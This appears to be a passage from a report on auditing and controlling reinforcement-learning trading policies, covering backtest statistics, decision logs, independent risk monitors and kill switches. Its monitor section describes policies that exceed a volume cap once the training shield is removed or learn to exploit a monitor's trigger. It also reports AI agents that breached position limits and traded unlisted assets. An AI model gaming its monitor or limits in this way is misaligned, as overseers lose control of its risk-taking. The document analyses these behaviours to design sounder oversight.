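That is about three breaches a year. To show that the rate is below 0.1% a day, or one breach every four years, the firm would need about 3,000 days without a breach, which is 12 years of trading.

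Real breaches cluster, which makes a clean year even weaker evidence. A test year without a crisis would have missed every breach by the equal-weight portfolio that Yıldız and colleagues tested. If only ten-day blocks are independent, a clean year contains 25 observations and, by the same calculation, breaches in up to 11% of blocks would be consistent with that result. That is still about three episodes a year, but each could last up to ten days.

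Running more seeds over the same year doesn't show how the policy would perform in other market conditions, because every run faces the same market. It does show how reliable the training is. If five training runs all pass, the true failure rate among runs could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 30 passes, that upper bound falls to about 10%. A simulator can supply 3,000 more days in minutes, but any bound calculated from those days applies only to the simulated market.

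### The best of 100 backtests

A backtest runs a strategy on historical data. When a developer tries many strategies and keeps the best, the winner's result is partly luck. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, its annual Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a standard error of about 1/√5, or 0.45. Among 100 such strategies with independent, normally distributed estimates, the highest estimate is on average 2.5 standard errors above zero, which is a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1.

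The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, proposed by Bailey and López de Prado, compares the winner with this lucky result instead of with zero. Let *N* be the number of strategies tried, σ_S the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The expected best result without skill is

$$S_0=\sigma_S\Big[0.423\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)+0.577\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(1-\frac1{eN}\Big)\Big].$$

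The deflated ratio for a winner with Sharpe ratio *S* over *T* days is then

$$\mathrm{DSR}=\Phi\left(\frac{(S-S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-aS+\tfrac{b-1}{4}S^2}}\right),$$

where *S* and *S*₀ are daily figures, *a* is the skewness of the returns and *b* their kurtosis, a measure of how fat the tails are. The denominator makes the test stricter for strategies with frequent small gains and occasional large losses.

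Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.3 over five years, with roughly normal returns. It appears to have skill with 99.8% confidence when tested against zero. But even if none of the 100 had skill, the best would be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of *S*₀ = 1.13. Testing against *S*₀ instead lowers the confidence to 65%. The strategy would need a Sharpe ratio of about 1.87 to reach 95%.

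The correction works only if *N* includes every discarded reward weight, asset list, test period and seed that the developer could have selected for the best result. If the 100 strategies are small variations on one idea, their results will be close together, which lowers σ_S and the hurdle. Zhu and Cai suggest keeping a ledger of all attempts, because nobody can reconstruct *N* from the final paper. Choosing the run with the fewest breaches biases a safety result in the same way.

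The equity allocation system in *EvoNash-MARL* (2026) returned 499% from January 2014 to January 2024, compared with 204% for the S&P 500 fund SPY. The winning version is called v21, which suggests that there were many earlier ones. The evidence of an improvement was weak in tests that accounted for comparing several models. The paper acknowledges this and warns against treating the return as what an investor could expect in live trading.

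### PPO-HRAP

Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, trained a policy to divide money between SPY and cash. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2017, validated it on 2018 to 2019 and tested it on 2020 to 2022, and charged 0.1% on every trade. The policy's inputs include its current drawdown, and the reward penalises only increases in drawdown. A fund that has moved to cash therefore stops incurring the penalty, whereas it would continue to incur one under Yerra and Allam's formula.

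The main comparison uses one seed, number 42. Duong and Huynh then repeated the test with five seeds, including 42.

| | Return, seed 42 | Sharpe, seed 42 | Largest drawdown, seed 42 | Mean return, five seeds | Mean Sharpe, five seeds | Mean largest drawdown, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-HRAP | 27.62% | 0.64 | 18.47% | 27.25% | 0.62 | 18.76% |
| PPO with a fixed drawdown penalty | 5.91% | 0.33 | 9.51% | 5.75% | 0.13 | 35.54% |
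| SAC trained for profit | 17.60% | 0.34 | 34.10% | 19.78% | 0.86 | 4.69% |
| Holding SPY | 17.60% | 0.34 | 34.10% | – | – | – |

With seed 42, PPO-HRAP had roughly half the drawdown of holding SPY and earned more. The fixed penalty seemed to reduce drawdown further, with a much lower return, but its average drawdown over five seeds was slightly worse than that of holding SPY. Duong and Huynh acknowledge that SAC, a simpler learner with no drawdown penalty, had better average risk ratios than PPO-HRAP but a lower return.

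The two sets of results can't both be right if they describe the same runs. A 34.10% drawdown for SAC with seed 42 would by itself bring the five-seed average to at least 6.8%, but the reported average is 4.69%. For the fixed penalty, the reported standard deviation across seeds is 3.2 points, but five values that include 9.51% and average 35.54% must have a standard deviation of at least 13 points. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, SAC's advantage and the fixed penalty's low drawdown are equally uncertain.

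It is also unclear how much of PPO-HRAP's result comes from learning. The executed equity weight is

$$w=0.4\,a+0.6\,w^{*},$$

where *a* is the network's output, between −1 and 1, and *w*\* comes from a hand-written rule. The rule asks for 100% in equities when recent prices are rising and the VIX is not unusually high, 50% when prices are rising but the VIX is high, and a short position of 80% when prices are falling and the VIX is at crisis levels. In a crisis of this type the fund must be short by between 8% and 88%, whatever the network does.

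The network in PPO-HRAP may have contributed very little. When Duong and Huynh trained PPO for profit alone, the seed-42 policy simply held SPY. If PPO-HRAP's network also output 100% equities every day, the rule would still cut exposure whenever the VIX rose. PPO-HRAP was fully invested on 54% of test days, which requires both the network and the rule to output 100%. In validation, raising the rule's share of the formula from 30% to 70% steadily reduced the largest drawdown from 18.9% to 16.5%. The rule also makes up 60% of the formula and is the same in every run, which helps explain why the results varied so little between seeds.

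Running the rule alone and replacing the network's output with a constant 100% are two easy controls that would help show whether the network improves results. The paper reports neither. If either control matched PPO-HRAP, the firm could drop the network and have a much simpler system to approve.

The comparison with holding SPY is also less certain than it looks. Over three years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.58. Even if the two portfolios' returns had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.37, larger than the measured gap of 0.30. PPO-HRAP traded 51 times the value of its portfolio during the test, at a cost of about 5% of the fund. If trading costs were about 0.26% per trade, its extra return would disappear. SPY normally costs far less than that to trade, so the policy might keep some of its extra return, but the listed costs exclude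 the charge for borrowing shares to sell short. The example fund bans short positions and has a 10% drawdown limit, so it couldn't use the policy anyway.

### Learned policies against simple ones

Retests of earlier methods are useful because the people running them have less reason to favour those methods. *Self-supervised Clipped-objective Reinforcement Leaning Framework for Risk-aware Portfolio Management* (Mu, 2026) tested four published reinforcement learning methods on three Chinese share indices from January 2022 to April 2024. On the large-company index, a momentum rule, which buys recent winners and sells recent losers, earned 1.7% a year, compared with 0.8% for the best of the four. On the other two indices, a decision-tree model earned 7.2% and 10.6% a year, compared with 5.6% and 8.9% for the best of the four.

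Mu's reinforcement learning method outperformed all of these, with 18.1%, 8.0% and 19.6%. But the paper doesn't report trading costs, seeds or a validation period, and Mu chose some settings separately for each index. The poor results for the four older methods are somewhat more convincing, although Mu had little incentive to tune them carefully. Yerra and Allam had less reason to favour their baseline, and their drawdown-penalised PPO policy still averaged a Sharpe ratio of 0.92 over 21 seeds, below the 1.03 for holding equal amounts of the same shares.

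*Foresee to Trade* (2026) reports that its policy had the highest average return in five portfolio settings with ten seeds each. When trading costs rose from 1 to 50 basis points, the policy kept more than 95% of its return in four settings and 85% in the fifth, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on low trading costs. *FR-LUX* also reports the best Sharpe ratio after costs, and corrects for multiple comparisons. However, its statistics treat each combination of regime and cost level as a separate observation, even though changing the cost doesn't create a new market history.

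In *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026), the policy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.75 on the training data to 0.41 on new data. The ratio for equal weighting fell from 0.45 to 0.13, so the policy kept nearly all of its lead. The policy traded about seven times as much as equal weighting, which makes that lead sensitive to trading costs.

A learned policy should have to beat an equal-weight portfolio as well as mean-variance optimisation, which calculates weights from estimated returns and covariances. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) found that a learned policy beat mean-variance optimisation in ten historical tests, but Zhu and Cai point out that such optimisers have long struggled to beat equal weights on new data. Language-model traders also struggle to beat equal weights, even when trading is free, according to *MemTrial* (2026).

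Reviews don't settle whether reinforcement learning improves trading. Hoque and colleagues conclude that it generally offers advantages, especially in market making, but they rely on published results and synthetic data and did not rerun the original studies. Zhu and Cai find no public evidence that any general AI method earns lasting excess returns after costs across different market regimes. If a firm's policy can't clearly beat a simple rule in the firm's own tests, the firm should probably trade the rule, because it is cheaper to run and a risk manager can check by hand how it behaves at the risk limits.

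## Keeping records that a risk manager can audit

Tests describe how a policy usually behaves, but an auditor often starts with a single trade, such as an unexplained $2.3m purchase of gold. The auditor will want to know what inputs the policy received, what trade it proposed, which limit changed the proposal and what order the firm sent to the market. They will also want to know who approved this version of the policy and whether someone else can reproduce the decision. Zhu and Cai point out that even a profitable system can be unacceptable if nobody can trace its data source, model version or chain of approval.

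### From the auditor's questions to a record

The record has to include the exact numbers that entered the policy's network and the time each one arrived. A link to a price database isn't enough, because data vendors correct prices later and a replay would then use figures that nobody had at the time. Some policies also carry a memory from one decision to the next. Borjigin and He's execution policy uses a network with this kind of memory (an LSTM), so it can respond differently to identical market data at ten and at noon. For these policies, the firm must also save the contents of the memory, or every input since the start of the day.

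The record needs a separate field for the proposed action, which can't be recovered from the executed action because the shield can turn several proposals into the same portfolio. The record should also state whether the proposal was the policy's mean action or a random draw, and include the seed if it was a draw.

Approval applies to the policy, the shield's settings and the mandate together, but the settings may change during the day. *Tail-Safe Hedging* proposes triggers that adjust them automatically, for example by tightening the limit on changes in trade size after ten minutes of heavy use. A version number approved in September wouldn't show which limit applied on a Tuesday in October, so each entry needs the values in force at the time. Recording them matters because an automatic change can make a problem worse. If too few trades pass the paper's signal gate, for example, one trigger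 raises the gate's threshold, which blocks even more trades. The paper's list of known failures recommends lowering the threshold for the same symptom.

To make decisions reproducible, *Tail-Safe Hedging* recommends saving random seeds, software versions, hardware details and an identifier for the exact code and settings. Its solver starts each calculation from the previous answer and stops once the new one is close enough, so a replay may differ in the last decimal places. The firm should decide in advance how large a difference to accept, and have someone outside the desk replay a random sample of decisions every night. Without these replays, the firm may not discover that a field is missing until an auditor asks for it.

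This is a complete entry for the example fund's trade on Tuesday, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | No. 4117, 6 October 2026, 19:40:00 UTC |
| Inputs | Saved copy 4117-A; newest price arrived at 19:39:58 |
| Portfolio before | $92.0m; 55/35/10; peak $100m; drawdown 8.0% |
| Versions | Policy 3.2, shield 1.8, mandate 5; settings in force saved with the inputs |
| Approval | Head of risk, 14 September 2026, for this combination of versions and up to $100m |
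| Proposed action | 65/25/10; mean action, no random draw |
| Limits tested on the proposal | Equities 5 points over the 60% cap; all others passed |
| Limit that changed it | Equity cap; multiplier 0.075 |
| Solver | Optimal solution in 3 milliseconds; no limit relaxed |
| Executed action | 60/27.5/12.5; one-day CVaR 1.3% against a limit of 2% |
| Orders | Buy $4.6m equities, sell $6.9m bonds, buy $2.3m gold |
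| Fills | Complete at 19:52; lowest sale price 0.02% below the best bid; at most 3% of market volume |
| Trading cost | $6,900 |
| Human intervention | None |
| Replay | Risk function, 7 October, 06:00; same weights to within 0.01 points |
| Fingerprint of entry 4116 | 9c41…e07b |

The entry shows that the whole $2.3m gold purchase came from the shield. The policy had proposed leaving gold at 10%, but the shield had to reallocate the 5 points it took from equities, and it split them evenly between bonds and gold. If an auditor objects to that split, the remedy is to use a different distance measure in the shield, because retraining the policy would not fix it.

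The firm needs a record of every decision, including those the shield didn't change and those that led to no trade. Zhu and Cai treat anything a study doesn't report as unknown, never as favourable. The same rule suits an audit, where a blank solver field shouldn't count as a pass.

### Solver logs as explanations

At every step, the filter in *Tail-Safe Hedging* logs the active limits (those with no room left), the tightest of them, any shortfall it had to allow, and whether the solver found an optimal answer in time. When the executed trade differs from the proposed one, the filter adds an "Explanation Record" with the names of the active limits, the multiplier on the tightest, the distance between the two trades, and a plain-English sentence.

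The filter's correction to an action is exactly the sum of one adjustment from its charge for trading costs and one from each active constraint, whose size depends on that constraint's multiplier. The example fund's shield has no charge for trading costs, so its corrections come from the constraints alone. On Tuesday the equity cap lowered the equity weight by 7.5 points, and the requirement that weights total 100% raised every asset's weight by 2.5 points. These add up to the shield's changes of −5, +2.5 and +2.5, and an auditor can check the sum by hand.

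Recording only the name of the tightest limit can still mislead. Suppose the mandate also required at least 40% in bonds and gold together, which in a fully invested fund is the same rule as the 60% equity cap. The solver could assign the multiplier to either rule or split it between them, and any of these choices would be mathematically valid. Multipliers also depend on units, so comparing one on leverage with one on percentage weights means little. The record should therefore list every active limit.

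*Tail-Safe Hedging* sorts events into three levels of severity. Any difference between the proposed and executed trade is at the lowest level and requires a log entry but no halt. A shortfall on a limit, or repeated use of the full permitted change in trade size, leads to a partial freeze and a review within a day. A solver failure requires a review within four hours. The lowest level will probably have many entries, since trading costs lead the filter to adjust even proposals that comply. A firm could exclude these entries by counting only adjustments made when at least one limit is active. A policy that the filter overruled on 210 days out of 250 might also stay at the lowest level all year. To catch this, the paper has staff track how often each limit is the tightest, and check for persistent bottlenecks and measure the average correction in weekly or monthly reviews.

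None of these fields explains why the policy proposed 65% in equities. The log does include a score for how well the trade matches a set of market signals, but a trade can match a signal that the policy didn't use.

### Explaining what the policy proposed

One approach, *feature attribution*, leaves the network as it is and divides credit for its output among the inputs. Let *f*(*x*) be the proposed equity weight for inputs *x*, and *x*⁰ a baseline, such as an average day. The method gives each input *j* a share φ*ⱼ* so that

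$$\sum_j \varphi_j=f(x)-f(x^0).$$

Shapley values, a common choice, are calculated by switching the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging each input's effect across those orders.

A hypothetical policy holds 65% in equities when prices are rising and volatility is low, and 40% otherwise. Both conditions hold today, and the baseline is a day with falling prices and high volatility, when the policy would hold 40%. Switching either input first to today's value changes nothing, and switching the other then adds 25 points, so averaging over both orders gives each input 12.5 points. If volatility alone rose, equities would fall to 40%, not to the 52.5% that a risk manager would naturally infer from this attribution. Using a baseline of falling prices and low volatility is an equally correct application of the method, but it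 gives the price trend all 25 points and volatility none.

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the policy does, and a firm with good records can test this easily. The tester takes a logged decision, changes the input that the explanation names, reruns the frozen policy and compares the new output with the predicted one. In the example, the predicted fall is 12.5 points and the actual fall is 25. The average gap over a few hundred logged decisions shows how far to trust the explanation method on this policy, and the tester should calculate it separately for each regime. However, changing one input can create a market that never occurs, such as calm share prices with the VIX at 60, and the network's response there may mean very little.

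Another check is to train a policy in a simulator where only one input affects returns, confirm by experiment that the policy relies on it, and see whether the method identifies that input. Passing is necessary, but it doesn't show that the method works on a policy with hundreds of inputs.

The alternative is a policy simple enough to read, such as a decision tree with a handful of thresholds. The policy is its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful by construction. PPO-HRAP, which splits money between shares and cash, is only partly readable. Its formula gives 60% of the weight to a hand-written rule and 40% to a neural network. If the rule gives 100% in equities and the fund holds 80%, an auditor can read the rule and work out that the network output 0.5, but can't see why.

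Some developers train a decision tree to imitate a network and present the tree as the explanation. If the two agree on 95% of trading days, the tree fails to explain the network's decisions on about 12 days a year, and those could easily be the days of a crisis. A firm can avoid this by trading on the tree itself. This may sacrifice little performance, given how often simple rules matched learned policies in historical tests, and the firm can measure the difference by running both on the same data.

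How much an auditor needs a tested explanation of the policy's trades depends on the limit. An auditor can check compliance with the equity cap without knowing why the policy holds equities. For a soft limit, the desk has to justify each breach in writing, and an untested attribution chart is a poor justification.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A record helps an auditor only if the desk can't quietly rewrite it after a bad week. The standard protection is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the input. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before:

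$$c_n=\mathrm{hash}(\text{entry}_n,\;c_{n-1}).$$

If someone edits entry 4117, its hash changes, and so does every later one. A person with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so at the end of each day the firm should send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the auditor or the fund's custodian. *Tail-Safe Hedging* recommends storing hashes with its explanation records and giving internal audit read-only access. This helps, but a hash stored next to its entry offers little protection, because anyone who can change the entry can also change the hash.

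The chain reveals changes made after the fingerprint left the firm, but not entries that were false when written or trades that were never logged. The software should log the proposal before it sends any order, so that nobody can write the proposal to fit the result.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of compliance

A client may want evidence that a firm kept to its limits, while the firm doesn't want to reveal its trades. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Borjigin and He designed one for their execution policy. The secret input is the day's list of actions, and the public inputs are the market's volumes and best bids. A program called a circuit checks every minute of the day against the volume cap, the price limit and the ban on self-trading, and outputs 1 only if every check passes. The firm then publishes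 a proof that it knows a list of actions for which the output is 1. Borjigin and He expect the proof to be a few hundred bytes long and to take between seconds and a minute to compute for a day of 390 decisions.

The researchers never generated a proof. In the experiment, they checked the trading logs in the ordinary way and "conceptually" passed them to a mock verifier. The claim that the system provides "irrefutable evidence of compliance" therefore describes the intended design rather than a demonstrated result.

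The design as described also doesn't tie the proof to the firm's actual trades. A list with no trades in it passes every check, so a firm could publish a valid proof on a day when it broke every rule. To prevent this, the firm has to publish a fingerprint of its actual trade log, and the circuit has to check that the secret list produces the same fingerprint. Borjigin and He mention committing to the trading data in this way, but only as future work.

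Even a repaired proof covers only the rules and data that the firm supplies, so it can't detect a trade missing from the log. Checking the ban on self-trading requires the orders of every algorithm in the firm. The result for the volume cap depends on whether the circuit uses the shield's estimate of market volume or the actual figure, because a sale can be within the cap for the estimated volume but exceed the cap for the actual volume. Compliance with limits that rest on a forecast is harder to prove. Borjigin and He note that a proof about CVaR would be more complex because it concerns a distribution of outcomes, and at best it would show that the firm had applied its own risk model correctly.

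A firm's risk manager does not need any of this, because they can read the log. A supervisor with the power to demand records usually does not need it either. The natural users are clients and investors, but an auditor's signature may be cheaper for them.

### Reconciling the log with the market

Reconciliation checks the record against what happened. Each day someone takes the previous day's holdings, adds the logged fills and any client payments, and compares the result with the custodian's figures. After Tuesday's trade the example fund should hold $25.3m of bonds. If the custodian reports $26.0m, then $0.7m of the sale didn't go through, and the fund has spent money it doesn't have on equities and gold. A fill at the broker with no decision number is more worrying, because it means a person or another program is trading in the fund's name.

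Some of a running system's activity can fall outside its policy's own rules. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,627 positions that four AI agents closed between February and August 2026, mostly in cryptocurrencies. The agents, which belong to the researchers' company, Hygentra, are prompted AI models and did not learn by reinforcement. Each position had a stop (a price at which to cut the loss) and a profit target, but 323 positions (12.3%) closed for some other reason, such as a correction to match the exchange's records, an event at the exchange or the end of a trading run. Only 483 of the 2,627 positions involved real orders, so 12.3% isn't a failure rate for live trading.

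Without a field for the reason, these exits would have distorted the results. One agent, a breakout trader, made a small overall profit that came entirely from 26 positions closed outside its rules. Those positions gained 0.40% on average, while the rest lost 0.002%. An auditor who saw only the profit would have credited the strategy, but most of the 26 positions closed in a period in August when a configuration flag had switched off the stops and targets during a software migration.

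The same data show how a compliance report can miss breaches. Each agent could hold at most five positions, but one exceeded that limit for 28 days, holding as many as seven. Naja and colleagues report this as the only case in their compliance tests where an agent did something its mandate didn't permit. But 165 positions, about 6% of the total, were in two cryptocurrencies missing from the agents' declared list of assets, and none of the five tests checked that list. From May, each agent also had a second trading run alongside the first. The study counts positions separately for each run, so an agent could hold ten and still pass. An auditor should ask for a test of every rule in the mandate, with a definition of what each test counts.

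Naja and colleagues publish their trade data with a hash, which is more than most firms offer. Outsiders can recalculate the results from the data and use the hash to check that the file hasn't changed since publication. To check that the file is complete, they would need the exchange's records.

### What bank supervisors expect

*Tail-Safe Hedging* bases its records partly on a 2011 letter from US bank supervisors about managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that letter with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30bn in assets, so it wouldn't apply to the example fund unless a large bank ran it.

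The agencies recommend that a bank start with a clear statement of a model's purpose and normally validate the model before its first use. If the bank urgently needs the model before validation is complete, it should restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. Validation examines the design, compares outputs with real outcomes and continues as markets change. Where the theory behind a model is hard to assess, the agencies accept that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical, an approach that suits neural networks. They also describe "effective challenge", which is criticism of the model by experts with enough independence and standing to force changes. The bank keeps an inventory of its models and documents recommendations, responses and exceptions.

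All of this concerns the model over its lifetime. A bank could have a full model inventory and a thorough validation report and still be unable to explain a single order, so the firm's own rules have to require a record of trading decisions.

It is unclear whether the guidance covers a learned trading policy. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers other AI models. A network that outputs three portfolio weights isn't generative, because it produces no text or images, but it might count as agentic. The guidance doesn't define "agentic", reinforcement learning researchers have called their programs agents for decades, and a policy that sends orders without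 approval acts on its own. Someone could also argue that portfolio weights are decisions, not estimates, so the policy doesn't meet the definition of a model.

The guidance probably covers a frozen policy that proposes weights. "Agentic AI" now mostly means systems that plan their own steps and use software tools, whereas a fixed function from market data to weights resembles the statistical models that the guidance clearly covers. This reading becomes weaker as the policy gains authority to choose its own data or to keep learning in live trading. A bank would be wise to record which reading it has adopted and why.

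Other parts of the same trading system are easier to classify. The definition covers the model that estimates CVaR. It excludes the check that equities stay below 60%, because that is a deterministic rule with no statistical or financial theory behind it. A barrier filter that sets its assumed market fall from recent volatility belongs in the inventory because it relies on a statistical estimate. Market-access rules apply to the order checks whether or not they count as models.

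The agencies expect a bank's general risk management to cover whatever the guidance leaves out. The guidance isn't enforceable, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring it, but supervisors can still act on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance's scope may also change. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced plans in its bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI.

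## Separating the risk monitor from the trading policy

Records help an auditor find out what went wrong, but a fund also needs a risk monitor, a system or team independent of the policy that can notice problems during trading and has the power to stop the policy. While the shield checks individual orders, the monitor measures the fund's actual holdings and losses and checks whether the shield is working.

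### What independence requires

A monitor in another department can still fail together with the policy if they share software or data. The monitor's developers should therefore work from the mandate and not reuse the desk's code. If the desk's code leaves equity futures out of the equity weight, a monitor built on it will report the same wrong weight. Writing separate code needn't take much work, because the monitor mostly adds up positions and compares the totals with limits.

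The monitor also needs prices from another vendor and positions from the broker or custodian. Its numbers will never match the desk's exactly, so the firm has to set a tolerance. A difference above that tolerance should stop the policy from adding risk until someone explains it. Averaging the two prices would only hide the fault.

The policy's login should let it place orders but not change limits, and the monitor's login should let it cancel orders and block new ones. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar division in a language-model agent that trades US shares and options in a simulated brokerage account at live prices. The agent can revise its own trading rules, but only the human operator can change its risk caps, its access keys or its authority to trade without approval. AllPath runs on a single consumer computer, so it is less well separated in other respects. A firm should give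 its monitor a connection to the broker that doesn't pass through the desk's servers, because a stop command sent through a crashed server may never arrive.

The monitor's staff should report to the chief risk officer and have the authority to stop trading without asking the desk. The desk shouldn't be able to lift a stop on its own. The firm can test this authority with an unannounced drill in which the duty risk officer cancels the policy's orders during trading hours and records how long it takes.

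A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. In AllPath, all four live strategies sat in draft status for days. The program that watches prices skips drafts, so none of their stop-losses was active, yet every screen displayed the strategies as normal. The operator eventually found the problem by hand and added a permanent "not monitored" badge. A firm could also have the monitor send a signal every few seconds. If the signal is more than 30 seconds late, the gateway that passes orders to the broker would automatically refuse any order that adds risk.

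### Why a training shield is not a monitor

A policy trained with a shield adapts to it. Borjigin and He's policy, for example, exceeded its volume cap once the shield was turned off. A shield can't guard against its own failure, so a monitor has to.

Developers could weaken a monitor in the same way by including its interventions in training. For example, if the monitor blocks new risk at a drawdown of 9%, a policy trained against this trigger may learn to take as much risk as possible at 8.9%. Giving the policy its current limits is reasonable, but the monitor's triggers should stay out of the simulator and the reward.

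The shield and the policy may also share a faulty data feed. Suppose the example fund is at its 60% cap, with $55.2m of its $92m in equities, and the feed shows share prices 10% too low. The shield then calculates an equity weight of 57.4% and lets the policy buy another $2.2m. The true weight rises to 62.4%, but the log shows no breach. A monitor would need its own source of prices to catch the error, because the shared feed would give it the same wrong weight.

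Sharing data can remove most of the benefit of a second check. If the shield and the monitor each miss one fault in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one fault in 10,000. If half of each one's misses come from a shared data feed, both will miss at least one fault in 200.

### Knight Capital and Citigroup

Regulators have published detailed findings on two cases in which the controls around conventional trading algorithms failed. A learned policy would depend on the same kinds of control.

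On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician had installed new order-routing code on seven of eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server. When customer orders reached this server, it kept sending orders to the market without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

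Knight's tool for monitoring positions sent no automatic alerts, so people had to watch it. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2m limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Staff looked for the fault while orders were still going out, and removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old function there too.

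On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58m of shares but created a basket worth $444bn. According to the FCA's notice of May 2024, the firm's controls blocked $255bn of the basket, and the other $189bn went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4bn before the trader cancelled the order. No hard limit rejected the basket as a whole. A pop-up had warned the trader, who could dismiss it without scrolling through all the messages. The firm's real-time monitoring also escalated alerts too slowly.

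In both cases the firm had measurements or warnings that could have revealed the problem, but no system used them to stop trading completely. The example fund can avoid part of this problem with a hard daily limit on the total value of its orders. Tuesday's three trades came to $13.8m, so a limit of $30m would leave room for normal trading and still stop a runaway program.

Simple limits like these matter more for a learned policy because its faults may be harder to recognise. An engineer can check a conventional algorithm's orders against its written rules. A strange order from a neural network might be a fault or a response to unusual market data, and the monitor should be able to stop the order before anyone knows which.

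### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 (the market-access rule) applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The EU's equivalent, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (RTS 6), applies to investment firms that use algorithms to trade. Neither rule distinguishes learned policies from hand-written algorithms.

| | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
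| Before an order | Block orders that exceed credit or capital thresholds, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates | Apply price collars and caps on value, volume and messages; disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions |
| During trading | Send execution reports to surveillance staff immediately | Have both the trader and an independent risk function monitor trading; generate alerts within five seconds |
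| Emergency stop | No specific kill switch | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Control | The broker must control its risk checks directly and exclusively, with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks | The risk function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader |
| Review | At least once a year, with a certificate from the chief executive | A yearly self-assessment and validation |

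The requirement for exclusive control means a US broker can't rely on a customer's shield in place of its own financial checks. A fund that trades through a broker therefore normally has a second set of order limits that neither its desk nor its policy can change. Knight, the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule, paid $12m. Zhang cites the rule as a forerunner of AllPath's order checks.

RTS 6 also lets a firm send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only temporarily, in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. This would rule out a setting that lets the desk switch off the shield for an afternoon.

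The EU rule requires firms to track which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm would have to cancel every desk's orders to stop one policy. A policy and the execution algorithm that places its orders should therefore have separate identifiers.

Both rules mainly cover orders and give less guidance on the positions that remain after a stop. When a post-trade control under RTS 6 detects a problem, the firm may have to adjust or shut down the algorithm, or arrange an orderly withdrawal from the market. The firm has to decide what counts as orderly, preferably in advance.

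### An escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a list of increasingly drastic responses, with a trigger and an owner for each. This one is for the example fund:

| Response | Trigger | What happens | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Drawdown reaches 8%, or one-day CVaR exceeds 2% | The desk explains the figure within one business day | Duty risk officer |
| Block new risk | Drawdown reaches 9%, the desk's and monitor's positions differ by more than $0.5m, or the monitor's signal is late | The gateway accepts only orders that reduce risk | Automatic; only the head of risk can lift the block |
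| Cancel orders | A trade has no decision number, orders for the day exceed $30m, or the fund exceeds 10% of market volume | The kill switch cancels all live orders and refuses new ones | Automatic, or the duty risk officer; only the head of risk can restart trading |
| Reduce | Drawdown reaches 9.5% | The fund sells half its equities within the volume cap | Head of risk, using traders outside the desk |
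| Close out | Drawdown exceeds 10% and the client decides to stop | The fund sells its remaining positions on an agreed timetable | Chief risk officer |

At its present drawdown of 8%, the fund has already triggered a warning. If it loses another $1m, the monitor will block new risk.

Responses to losses usually escalate in steps, but a software fault should trigger the kill switch immediately. A program that is sending a flood of orders by mistake could send thousands more while somebody reads a warning.

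For this fund, it makes sense to automate the responses that would lose less money if they were wrong and leave the others to a person. If the monitor wrongly blocks a purchase, the fund misses a gain at worst, but wrongly selling half its equities could lose it a lot of money. This arrangement wouldn't suit a bank that has to keep adjusting an options hedge.

A kill switch leaves existing positions open. If someone had stopped Knight's servers after ten minutes, the firm would still have owned whatever the servers had bought. The switch can also cancel one half of a paired trade. AllPath had a similar problem when software it depended on disappeared. It had already sold the related shares, but its attempts to close the option positions failed for two and a half hours. After using the switch, the duty risk officer should check half-finished trades first and send any missing orders by hand.

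A person should decide whether to restart and give a written reason. AllPath's drawdown breaker works this way. If the account falls too far from its peak, the agent's changes to its own rules need approval again until the operator resets the breaker. The breaker doesn't reduce any positions or stop the agent from trading under its existing rules. It never tripped during the study, so Zhang calls it untested by events. A firm can test its own breaker by feeding the monitor artificial losses.

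### How closing out can cause a loss

Suppose the fund's value falls to $90.5m, a drawdown of 9.5%, with $50m in thinly traded shares. The ladder requires it to sell $25m of them. Buyers will take $2.5m at the current price and another $2.5m for each 1% fall. If the fund sells the $25m at once, it receives on average 4.5% less than the current price and loses about $1.1m. The last sale is 9% below the starting price, so the fund's remaining shares also lose $2.25m on paper. The fund is now worth about $87.1m and its drawdown is 12.9%, even though no news has arrived and no other investor has sold.

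The fund's own sales have now pushed the drawdown past its limit. A fully automatic ladder would close out the rest, which would push prices down further. Part of the paper loss may disappear when the selling stops, but the fund won't recover the $1.1m.

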